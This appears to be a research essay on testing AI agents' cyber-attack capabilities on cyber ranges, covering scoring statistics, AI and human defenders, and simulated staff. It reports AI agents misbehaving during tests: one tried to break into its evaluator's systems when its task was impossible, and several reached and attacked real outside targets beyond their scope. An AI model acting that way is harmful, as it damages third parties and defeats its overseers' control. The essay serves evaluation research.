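The definition depends on the agent knowing the scope. The prompt in AISI's July 2026 tests listed the networks in scope but, as OpenAI notes, didn't tell the agents how they could use the open internet. If the rules don't cover an action, evaluators can't fairly call it cheating, and they may disagree about whether it counts as success.

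### Proof that the task is solvable

An agent can score zero because it is incapable or because the range is broken, and a test has no exercise control team to step in and find out which.

AISI once accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring it. The model it was testing kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. An impossible task can therefore be dangerous as well as uninformative, because an agent that has no legitimate way to complete it may try illegitimate ones.

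The usual way to prove that a range can be solved is to carry out a known solution on the finished version. SpecterOps, whose ranges come with known paths, also compares models with the rate at which people complete the ranges. The Fudan researchers knew there was a route through the wiki, so they could conclude that the agents had missed it. The solution should also fit within the budget, or the test is impossible in practice. It is best to run the solution again before each batch, because the range may have broken in the meantime.

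A range with no planted route can't come with proof that it is solvable. If all three models had failed on Zero Energy, AISI would not have known whether they were too weak or the network was too secure for anyone. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in, which showed that there was a route and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it in its failed attempts. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

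### Fixed conditions and repeated runs

To compare agents fairly, evaluators fix the model version, prompt, tools, budget, hints and starting state of the range. They fix the version because a later one under the same name may complete a range that the earlier one couldn't, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

For its shorter tasks, AISI keeps to a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can manage. A second set of runs with a higher limit would better show what the models can do, but those results would be less comparable with older ones.

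Evaluators should also decide in advance which runs to leave out. *AgentCyberRange* left out a GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault ended, which is uncontroversial provided that the agent didn't cause the fault. It also left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. Excluding refusals gives a fairer estimate of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but a misleading estimate of what an ordinary user would get from it.

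Results vary a great deal even under identical conditions. On one AgentCyberRange network, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with a standard tool, but on another attempt it wrote its own exploit and got in. Over three attempts at the web tasks without hints, it found 31 vulnerabilities, but only 17 of them more than once. The benchmark therefore reports both the average share of scored machines taken over per attempt and the share taken over in at least one of three attempts. Inside networks and without hints, GPT-5.5 reached 31.7 per cent on the first measure and 43.9 per cent on the second. The second is closer to the threat from an attacker who can try again.

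Statisticians express the uncertainty from a limited number of runs as an interval. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, so p is 0.3, n is 10, and the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent. The intervals for other results are as follows.

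| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, The Last Ones) | 2 to 40% |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April) | 11 to 60% |
| 7 of 10 (best earlier result that CAISI cites, The Last Ones) | 40 to 89% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 76 to 100% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 22 to 40% |

An agent could fail ten times in a row even if its true success rate were above a quarter, which would make it a serious threat to any company it attacked repeatedly. The confidence intervals for 1 success in 10 attempts and 3 in 10 overlap so much that the results can't show which model is better. Counting the steps each model reaches can show a much clearer difference than counting a handful of completions. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American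 models.

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per success on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 and take about 1,500 hours, though evaluators can run many copies of the range at once. A government institute can afford that, but no exercise organiser could repeat an exercise 100 times with the same people, who would know the way through after the first attempt.

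## Defenders, alarms and the cost of being noticed

Defence exercises always have defenders, because the exercises are meant to train them. Many capability tests have no defenders, so an agent can do things that would set off alarms throughout a real company and continue undisturbed.

A training exercise is working when the blue team notices the attack. Organisers design the attack so that learners have a fair chance of finding it, and the red team loses little when they do. In a test of an AI agent's capabilities, the defence is one of the obstacles, so being noticed has to make the rest of the attack harder or end it, as it would in a company with a competent security team.

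Even a small risk of being noticed adds up over a long attack. Suppose each action has a 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody. An agent that needs 50 actions to reach its objective will stay unnoticed about 61 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power 50), and one that needs 500 will stay unnoticed less than 1 per cent of the time. If nobody is monitoring the network, both agents get full marks. Real alarms aren't independent, since monitoring software tends to flag a given kind of action either every time or never, but trying everything is still a much worse strategy on a monitored network than on an unmonitored one.

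Breaking in and staying unnoticed also seem to be separate abilities. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on Irregular's well-scoped network attack tasks but only 52 per cent on evasion tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 51 per cent. Success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios more than doubled between the two models, while evasion barely improved. The suite that contains the evasion tasks has only 22 tasks in all, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but evaluators still can't assume that a model that is better at attacking is also better at avoiding detection.

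### Four kinds of defence

What a test can show about an agent depends on what happens when the agent does something suspicious.

| Setting | Response to a suspicious action | Claim that a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | The agent can complete this attack where nobody is looking |
| Monitoring that only records | An entry in a log, which evaluators read later | The same, plus how visible the agent was when noise cost it nothing |
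| Automatic blocking | Software applies a fixed rule, such as locking an account or cutting a connection | The agent can get past these controls with these settings |
| A defender who responds | A person or an AI agent investigates and acts | The agent can succeed against a defender with this skill, these powers and this much warning |

A range with no monitoring supports only a narrow claim, but that claim is useful because many small organisations have nobody watching their networks. Failures are also informative, because an agent that can't finish an attack unopposed probably wouldn't finish it against defenders if its budget were the same.

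Recording alarms takes little effort and doesn't disturb the run, so evaluators can do it on any range. The record shows when a security team would first have had a chance to notice the agent. But an agent that loses nothing by setting off alarms has no reason to avoid them, so the record doesn't show how stealthy it could have been. A simple count of alarms can also mislead. Holm and Helgeson, for example, got similar numbers of serious alerts from an attack tool that compromised nearly every machine and from one that compromised none.

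Automatic blocking applies the same rules to every agent, which makes scores easy to compare. But fixed rules don't change in response to failed attempts. An agent can fail fifty times and succeed on the fifty-first without anything on the network connecting the attempts, whereas a human analyst might well have connected them after the tenth.

Testing whether an agent can cope with opposition that changes during an attack requires a defender who responds. The defender can cut off a machine the agent is using, or change a password it has stolen, so that the agent has to find another way. Losing access limits how far the agent gets, so its final position already reflects the effect of being noticed. If evaluators instead deducted points for each alarm, they would have to decide how many alarms cancel out a stolen database.

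Some companies also attach alarms to decoys, so touching one could end an intrusion. The decoy hosts in AgentCyberRange, by contrast, mainly waste an agent's time.

### AISI's ranges

AISI has published results for ranges with almost no defences and, more recently, for one with automatic controls. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial one.

| Date (2026) | Model | Range | Full solves |
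|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
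| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but AISI explains that it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore little evidence of how well it can handle that equipment.

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower had defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms in April, and AISI still described the networks as "undefended" in its May post. This is a little surprising, because in February 2025 Ghanem criticised earlier cyber tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described AISI's own ranges as including defensive tools. Evidently, either these two ranges didn't have the tools or the tools had too little effect to count.

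The results therefore belong in the first row of the table of settings. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones, to the extent that it wasn't luck, means the newer version was better at attacking a network that nobody was monitoring. In April, AISI planned to add active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches individual machines.

According to Thesis9, Zero Energy had automatic controls but no security team monitoring the network or responding. Constantin reports that SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The successes show that the two Astra models can get past a set of carefully chosen automatic controls, at least when they start from a foothold and their makers' safeguards against misuse are switched off. They don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access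 or do damage on a live network.

This distinction affects how much the result supports OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates both models "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. Zero Energy is good evidence on that criterion, because a network can be hardened without anyone watching it. It would be much weaker evidence for a claim about companies with round-the-clock security staff.

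The length of the runs gives a rough idea of what such staff might have changed. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or longer, and GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Suppose an agent sets off a clear alarm after one hour and a team shuts it out eight hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at a little over five hours, would already have finished, but at least half of its runs would not have, so its 12 successes out of 12 would fall to 6 or fewer. The alarm and the delay are invented, and an agent that knew somebody was watching might hurry or act more quietly. But evaluators who record the time of each alarm could make the same calculation with real figures, with almost no extra work.

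### AI defenders on the same networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares attacks on the same networks with and without a defender. The attacker was always an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by one of the companies behind the study. Defenders could read logs, add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, change passwords and isolate machines.

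Some of the comparisons used two of the MHBench networks from Singer and colleagues. The attacker had 60 minutes, and its score was the number of flags it captured.

| Defence | 6-host network | 30-host network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on a web server | 4 of 6 | 18 of 30 |
| One defender, on a database server | Not tried | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on an employee's computer | Not tried | 20 or 21 of 30 |
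| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The two defender models did equally well, except for a single flag on the employee's computer. Placement mattered far more, because even a good defender has no effect if the attacker never goes through the machine it guards. On the small network, the attacker avoided the guarded web server by breaking into an identical one next to it. On the larger network, the defender on the database server made no difference because the attacker never reached the databases, even when there was no defender.

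Even an unsuccessful defender could delay the attacker. On the small network, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes when unopposed, but needed 53 minutes when Claude guarded the web server. A score that counts only flags would leave out most of that delay, which could matter a great deal to a company whose staff are on their way to the office.

The other comparisons used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a commercial supplier, in which success meant full control of a machine. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 hosts when unopposed but none when facing a defender. On an enterprise network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45 per cent.

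The study gives a headline range of 0 to 55 per cent for attackers' success. The upper figure is apparently what remained after that 45 per cent cut. Some results fall outside the range. Against single defenders on one machine, the attacker captured 60 to 70 per cent of the flags. With alias2-mini defending the enterprise network, the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, the same as with no defender. *Synthetic APTs*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the effect as a reduction *by* 0 to 55 per cent, which can't be right if some attackers went from complete success to none.

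The MHBench figures seem to come from one session per configuration, so a gap of a flag or two may be chance. The attacker once captured 21 flags against a defended network and 20 against the undefended one, and the defender presumably didn't help it. Having only one session matters little for the drop from 20 flags to none, which occurred under two different arrangements, with two different models defending.

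The failure of alias2-mini on the enterprise network is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing a defended range. This defender detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude did and removed malware that Claude left alone, but it never changed the passwords the attacker had stolen, and it locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. An evaluator who looked only at the time of the first alarm would have rated it the better defender. An attacking agent can be noticed early and still win, so a test has to record both when the defender noticed the attack and what the defender then achieved.

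### Winning by closing the network

The complete defensive victories on MHBench look less impressive given how the defenders won them. On the 30-host network, they set every machine's firewall to refuse connections, which kept the attacker out but also made every server unreachable for everyone else. A company that did this to its own website and databases would cause the kind of outage that many intruders want.

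Timing is another reason for caution. The defenders finished their initial hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed at least 22 minutes to get its first flag. The defenders therefore mostly closed the routes before there was much of an intrusion to notice. The zeros show that an AI agent can quickly lock down a small network, but not whether it would have caught an attacker already inside.

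Training exercises have long had a way to discourage defenders from stopping attacks by shutting everything down. In Cyber Czech, teams lost points for outages, so a team that disconnected all its systems would have been safe from the red team but finished last. Evaluators should adopt this rule. A defender that has to keep the website, email and databases working for legitimate users must leave some openings, as real defenders must, and the attacker's score then reflects how well the defender distinguishes attackers from legitimate users. The rule matters more in tests than in exercises, because an AI agent told to stop an attacker may consider shutting down the company's systems, which competent human defenders rarely do.

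The defenders also had advantages that few security teams have. On the commercial ranges, they started 30 minutes before the attacker, with network plans, administrative passwords and access to the monitoring systems. Some advantage is realistic, because defenders of a real network know it better than an intruder does. But a half-hour warning of an attack is unrealistic, and real teams usually need permission before they cut off a server. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A test against a defender who is allowed to take any action immediately probably understates what the attacker could achieve against most organisations today.

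### The same attacker on two commercial ranges

In June 2026, *Synthetic APTs* reported 20 more experiments on an enterprise and a military range from CYBER RANGES. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still recognise hacking groups by their methods if the groups used AI. In each experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in the style of one of five known groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended. Five styles, two defenders and two ranges make 20 combinations, so each apparently had one run.

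The researchers put a defender in every experiment because they could not have measured stealth without one. They wanted to know how long the attacker worked before the defender noticed, which actions gave the attacker away, and whether it could keep going once the defender fought back.

The attackers won an experiment if they gained control of the network's accounts or spread to at least three machines. They won all ten experiments on the enterprise range, taking between 2 and 12 hosts each time. They won none on the military range, where either the defenders contained them or the two sides reached a stalemate. Neither the group the attacker imitated nor the choice of defender changed who won.

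The study can't show that the defender stopped the attackers on the military range, because it has no undefended runs for comparison. Each experiment lasted about six hours, including the defender's half-hour head start, and an unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military range from the same supplier. If it was the same range, an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed even without a defender. The researchers argue that longer sessions would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before time was up. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the defender had blocked the routes or the network was too hard to cross anyway. A few six-hour runs with the defender switched off would separate the two explanations.

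The enterprise results are easier to interpret. The attackers succeeded with a defender present, mostly within two or three hours, so no comparison is needed to show that this kind of agent can beat this kind of defender on this kind of network.

In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines and used it for its own purposes. Adding a defence to a range can therefore give the attacker a new tool as well as an obstacle, so the undefended version of a test isn't always easier. Attacking this way should count as a success under the rule for unplanned routes, since real companies run this kind of software and a real intruder could take it over too.

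### Whether a score should depend on the defender

After repeating an earlier experiment, RAND called for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. In 2025, novices and technically skilled people struggled with a set of capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and an AI chatbot to help them. In 2026, RAND gave the same challenges, with little guidance, to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND concluded that tests with passive targets are becoming too easy to measure further progress, and that they also ignore the help AI gives to defenders.

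RAND concedes that such tests are considerably more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence is a serious objection. If an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs against a tired analyst and 20 per cent against an alert one, both figures reflect the analyst as well as the agent. Two institutes that test the same model on identical networks could publish very different scores because they hired different defenders.

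RAND replies that the realism is necessary now that models have outgrown simpler tests. That is a reason for evaluators to accept the drawback, but it doesn't make the scores more comparable. A better reply is that the chance of a successful intrusion depends on who is defending, so a score of "20 per cent against this defender" measures something real. A score from an undefended range also depends on the defender's skill, which is set to zero, and readers may forget that condition.

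Variation between defenders is also something evaluators can plan for. Suppose they test an agent against k defenders, with m runs against each. The variance of the average score is:

variance = τ²/k + σ²/(km)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the agent's true success rate from one defender to another, and σ² is the variance from luck between runs against the same defender. For an agent with an average success rate of 40 per cent and a τ of 20 percentage points, σ² is about 0.20. A hundred runs then give a standard error of about 20 points against a single defender, but about 8 points if they are divided among ten defenders. Adding more runs against the same defender barely lowers the error, because it reduces only the variance from luck.

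The number of defenders a test needs therefore depends on what the test is meant to show. One defender can be enough to rank two agents, as long as both agents face it and it isn't especially weak against one agent's habits. Estimating how often an agent would succeed across real companies requires a range of defenders, including poor ones, in roughly the proportions found at those companies.

Repeated runs are hard to staff with human defenders. At the median length, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would take about 185 hours in total. AISI tested between 10 and 13 November, so it must have run several copies of the range at once, and a security team would have had to watch all of them day and night. The team would also have learned the network and the agent's usual behavior, so it would have defended better in the twelfth run than in the first.

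AI defenders avoid most of these problems. Evaluators can fix the model version, instructions, powers and head start, and reset the defender's memory between runs. On MHBench, an AI defender costs between about $1 and $63 for a one-hour session. AI defenders still vary from run to run, as attacking agents do, and they introduce new problems. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had to put attacker and defender on separate machines so that neither could get the other's instructions, an advantage no real intruder could have.

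The same researchers' results also give some reason to doubt that AI defenders will keep pace with AI attackers. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender. On the enterprise network, its defence was no better than having no defender. Skill at attack and skill at defence evidently don't rise together, and the gap between them depends on the network.

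Evaluators who want to follow progress over several years could test agents against two AI defenders, one kept unchanged and one kept current. Scores against the unchanged defender would be comparable from year to year until agents beat it every time, while scores against the current one would show whether defence was keeping up with the agents. Both defenders should have to keep the company's services running.

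## Simulated users and background activity

A defender who has to keep a company's website and email working for legitimate users needs users to protect. On a cyber range, nearly all of these users are programs that browse the web, send messages and edit documents so that the network seems to have people working on it. Trainers value this activity highly, but its importance for an AI agent's score depends on what the simulated users leave behind, how they react and who is monitoring the network.

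### How programs imitate staff

People used to do much of this work by hand. Sonets (2016) wrote a master's thesis on reducing the manual work done by the User Simulation Team in cyber defence exercises.

Several later projects have reused or imitated GHOSTS, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson et al., 2018) describes simulated characters that browse the web, run commands, email one another and create office documents. Each character operates the browser installed on its machine, because the designers expected players to notice any shortcut. In one exercise, about 100 characters performed 1.65 million actions, or roughly 48 an hour each. The organisers reduced the pace after the first week in response to feedback.

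In ACTING, a European platform for exercises that span several ranges, organisers decide beforehand how many simulated users there are, what roles they have and when each performs each action (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, *ACTING*, 2026). "Grey" users create files and browse the web. "Blue" users respond to suspicious messages according to a profile, such as a basic or an advanced computer user, and "red" users carry out attacks. Trainers can change the timetable or the users' behaviour during the exercise.

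A program that imitates a user can leave traces of itself in the logs. *PicoDomain* (2020), a dataset of network activity, uses scripted browsing and file sharing but manual logins and logouts to avoid these traces. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé et al., 2021) avoids the problem by controlling each machine from outside, with a program that locates buttons on the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard with deliberately irregular movements.

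Dey and colleagues also map the relationships among the imaginary staff, so that friends exchange informal emails and developers open the code editor more often than managers. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the emails, but only about 20 per cent were usable, even with minor corrections. Current models write far better. *Chimera* (2025), which generates data about insider threats, uses language-model agents to play every employee and gives them a browser, a terminal and files.

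### What trainers want from the imitation

Trainers want credible surroundings and ordinary events that defenders must distinguish from the attack. If nobody else uses the network, every login belongs to the attacker. In one ACTING scenario, trainees investigate the theft of classified data from a military base, and the main difficulty is telling unauthorised access from normal traffic.

The background activity has to include some harmless behaviour that looks suspicious. Dey and colleagues point out that real staff scan networks and plug USB sticks into sensitive machines for innocent reasons, and that the available datasets contain little of this. Trainees who practise with simulated colleagues who never break rules may later treat every broken rule as an intrusion.

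The evidence that simulated users improve training is limited. Updyke and colleagues surveyed participants in three exercises that used GHOSTS and found that ratings of realism correlated positively with ratings of training value. However, only 22 of 62 participants responded, the same people gave both ratings, and no comparison group trained without simulated users. Christou and colleagues leave systematic evaluation of ACTING to future work.

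How closely the programs resemble people is easier to measure. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a university's network logs to distinguish laptops and desktops from devices such as printers, thermostats and servers. It was more than 90 per cent accurate. They then applied it to a popular user simulator, the human plugin for the attack tool Caldera. Three versions of the classifier gave the plugin average scores between 0.24 and 0.31, where 0.5 or more counts as human. Scores rose on all three when the researchers made the simulated users pause for an hour after a random number of tasks, as people do for lunch or a meeting.

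The low scores may be partly due to the machines, because Lamp and colleagues ran the plugin on Linux servers without its Windows tasks, and the classifier had learned to treat servers as non-human. The improvement from adding breaks is better evidence about behaviour, because the machines stayed the same.

### Traffic, state and reactions

A simulated user can add three things to an intruder's environment: passing traffic, such as visits to a news site; lasting state, such as an open session or a saved document; and reactions, such as reporting a suspicious message or following its instructions. The table applies the same test to these as to other features of a range.

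| Supplied by the user | Does it change what trainees can later do? | Does it change the conclusion about the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing traffic | Yes, because they have to find the attack in it | Only if a person or program is watching for intruders |
| Lasting state | Yes, if they have to investigate it or secure it | Yes, if it opens or closes a route to the objective |
| Reactions | Yes, because defenders have to deal with staff who report things and make mistakes | Yes, if the agent can contact the users or they can interfere with it |

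Most background traffic doesn't affect which routes an attacker can take through a network. For example, simulated users' visits to a news site don't change whether the attacker can reach the payroll server. Traffic does matter when it contains a password that an agent can capture by listening to the network. Evaluators should treat that password as they would one stored in a file.

The lasting state that users leave behind can matter even on a range with no monitoring. An administrator who logs in to an employee's computer may leave a session there that an intruder on the same machine can use. A builder can set up such a session once, without simulating a user, but then it never closes. If the session would be open 10 per cent of the time on the real network, an agent that checks once at a random moment would find it 10 per cent of the time there and every time on the range. A range where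 sessions open and close also tests whether the agent is patient enough to check again, which a permanent session doesn't.

Reactions are the hardest to repeat exactly because they depend on what the agent does. Passing traffic is much easier to repeat. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) describes user programs that make random choices from a starting number, or seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence of choices. Evaluators can give every agent the same set of seeds. They should not adopt ACTING's live changes, which help a trainer adapt a lesson but would give each agent a different test.

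### How false alarms hide an intruder

Suppose an analyst can examine 20 alerts a day, chooses them at random and always recognises a real one. An intruder causes 5 alerts that day, and innocent activity causes F. The chance that the analyst sees the intruder is one minus the chance that all 20 choices are false alarms:

chance of being seen = 1 − C(F, 20) / C(F + 5, 20)

Here C(n, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 alerts from n, which is zero when n is less than 20.

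| False alarms that day | Intruder causing 5 alerts | Intruder causing 50 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always seen | Always seen |
| 50 | 91% | Almost always seen |
| 500 | 18% | 86% |

The last column repeats the calculation for a clumsier intruder. On a silent network, the analyst catches both intruders every time. With 500 false alarms, the careful intruder is far more likely than the clumsier one to go undetected all day. A defended range with no background activity can therefore understate what a stealthy agent could do and hide how it differs from a noisy one.

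If nobody examines the alerts, all the numbers in the table become zero and the background traffic doesn't affect the score. More traffic matters only if it triggers more alerts. A million page views that trigger none leave the analyst with just the 5 real alerts to read.

Real analysts don't choose alerts at random. If 450 of the 500 false alarms are obviously minor and the analyst skips them, the chance of catching the careful intruder returns to 91 per cent. The chance of detection also rises over time. An intruder who causes 5 alerts a day among 500 false ones has an 87 per cent chance of being seen within ten days.

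Background traffic also affects automatic detectors, sometimes in ways a range builder wouldn't expect. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, generated four sets of traffic from an emulated company network and trained a detector on each. In one set, browsers kept querying the internal name server for an outside address it couldn't find, and these requests made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 recorded connections. Detectors did well on traffic like their training data, but their performance could collapse when the mix of traffic changed. If evaluators use such a detector as the defence, an agent may look stealthy merely because the simulated browser traffic has made the detector less accurate.

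### The same network with and without users

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports the closest thing to a direct test. The attack tool Lore had two hours to attack a network of 37 machines. Before each run, the researchers chose at random whether simulated staff would be present. The staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines remotely.

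The attack cost in the table rises with the number and importance of the machines Lore controlled and with how long it controlled them. Lore ran in both its "guided" setup, which follows the fastest route, and its "exploratory" setup, which allows a freer choice of targets.

| Defender | Version of Lore | Attack cost without users | Attack cost with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exploratory | 11,020 | 10,875 |
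| None | Guided | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | Guided | 931 | 1,479 |
| Trained agent | Guided | 816 | 1,435 |
| Agent trained with some false alerts | Guided | 1,673 | 1,655 |

With no defender, the users changed the attack cost by about 1 per cent, well within the normal variation between runs. With two of the three defenders, the users raised it by 59 and 76 per cent. The researchers suggest that Lore gained time while those defenders dealt with false alerts. The third defender, whose training had included false alerts, held Lore back as well with the users as without them.

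All three defenders did more damage to the company themselves when users were present, because they unnecessarily shut down or cut off more machines. Against guided Lore, the total cost of attack and defence rose by between 80 and 109 per cent. Yet the users only roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent for each type of attack step at each check. Software on the machines, such as the mail server and the Windows virus scanner, was already causing alerts without them.

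Five people with experience of reading logs also defended the network, always with users present. The two who faced exploratory Lore had an average total cost of 2,875, compared with 8,597 for the best automated defender, largely because they were better at ignoring false alerts. Two people is a small sample, but the gap is large. Background activity may hinder an AI defender much more than a human one, so evaluators who use AI defenders need to be especially careful to simulate it accurately.

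The result for the undefended network may not hold for a more resourceful attacker than Lore, which is an automated tool and not a language model. An agent that reads staff emails for clues, or waits for the administrator to log in, could benefit from users in ways that Lore did not. No published experiment seems to have put a language-model attacker on the same range with and without simulated users. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes close, but it varied the defenders. On a range that already has simulated staff, evaluators could run the missing experiment without new equipment by switching the staff off for half the runs.

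The researchers also discovered by accident how much simulated users' reactions can matter. They at first let the simulated staff switch on computers, as real staff can. When a defender shut down a machine to stop the attack, the staff turned it back on. The researchers removed this ability, although they noted that the staff had behaved like real users with poor security training.

### Staff who can be persuaded

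None of Lore's simulated colleagues could be talked into giving away a password. AISI's early ranges, which start the agent inside the network, also left out this kind of attack. Ghanem said in February 2025 that AISI did not test whether an agent already inside could use staff to get further. AISI's cyber team had also cut back on studies of targeted phishing. Ghanem explained that the team still considered the risk real but thought the existing evidence was good enough that it could work on other things.

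For some claims, this omission only narrows the result. If AISI concludes that an agent with a foothold can take over a certain kind of network by technical means, the absence of staff does not weaken that conclusion.

A range without simulated staff can underestimate how often an agent would take over a real company. Suppose the agent gets past the hardest step by technical means 30 per cent of the time, and could independently persuade an employee to let it past 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing that step is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent, so the 30 per cent measured on a range without staff is almost a third too low. Failures on such a range are also harder to interpret, because an agent that found no technical way through might have succeeded by asking an employee.

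But staff can also raise the alarm. Suppose an agent messages ten employees one after another, and each has a 10 per cent chance of obeying, a 5 per cent chance of reporting the message and otherwise ignores it. If nobody acts on reports, the agent has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one employee to obey. If the first report ends the attack, that chance falls to 54 per cent. With more vigilant staff, contacting anyone could be a mistake. Leaving staff out of the range removes both a way in and a source of alarms, so whether the range overstates or understates the agent's chances depends on the company. On balance, though, an agent that can choose whether to write to anyone should gain from having the option.

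Starting the agent inside the network has the opposite effect on any claim about attacks from outside, because the agent skips the first step, which in many real intrusions is deceiving an employee.

A range can include simulated staff who can be persuaded, but how easily they are fooled then affects the agent's score. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS to simulate separate "normal" and "victim" users. A victim who always falls for the trick is useful for producing attack traces for analysts to study. In a capability test, however, the agent would succeed in persuading that victim no matter how poor its message was.

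Language models could simulate more discerning phishing victims. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulates the email network of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, and has attackers send phishing messages from compromised internal accounts. Language models decide how the recipients respond, and the researchers compare these decisions with those of three automatic phishing detectors. Agreement with a detector wouldn't show that real employees would respond the same way, so evaluators also need results from trials with people.

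Until evaluators have such results for the kind of company they want to imitate, they could give simulated staff fixed chances of obeying and reporting, and publish the agent's score at several levels of gullibility.

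## Fictional settings and what the participant believes

The simulated staff in a cyber range work for a fictional company, and everyone who takes part in an exercise or test has to treat that company as worth defending or attacking. Trainees do this without forgetting that the company is fictional. In 2026, several AI agents went beyond the fictional setting during tests and attacked real people and organisations.

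### How trainees know where the fiction ends

Trainees agree to act as if the scenario were real. In return, organisers keep the story coherent and confine its consequences to the exercise. Medical educators call this a fiction contract. The ICONS Project at the University of Maryland, for example, wrote an insider-threat exercise for the US Department of Defense in which participants play five senior executives at an invented defence contractor. A participant might argue hard for suspending a suspect, but wouldn't report the suspect to the real police. People can rate a scenario as highly believable and still know it isn't happening.

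Several things remind trainees of the boundary, and an AI agent lacks most of them.

| What a trainee has | What an AI agent has |
|---|---|
| A briefing | A prompt, which may be incomplete or wrong |
| Rules about which systems are off limits | The same rules, if the prompt includes them |
| Colleagues and exercise control to ask | Usually nobody |
| A room, a timetable and a journey home | Only the text that its commands return |
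| A life spent mostly outside exercises | Training that took place largely in simulations |

A trainee can cope with a mistake in the briefing. A trainee who finds a working payment page on a network the instructor described as sealed will ask somebody about it. An agent may be unable to ask, or even to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end the run. As Anthropic reported in September, a fault in the test software blocked the command. The agent tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into an outside organisation's machine.

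### Real targets reached during tests

That was the fourth such incident Anthropic found. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other three. It was published on 30 July after a review of 141,006 test runs. All four incidents happened on ranges built by Irregular. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

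| Model | How it reached a real target | What its reasoning said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
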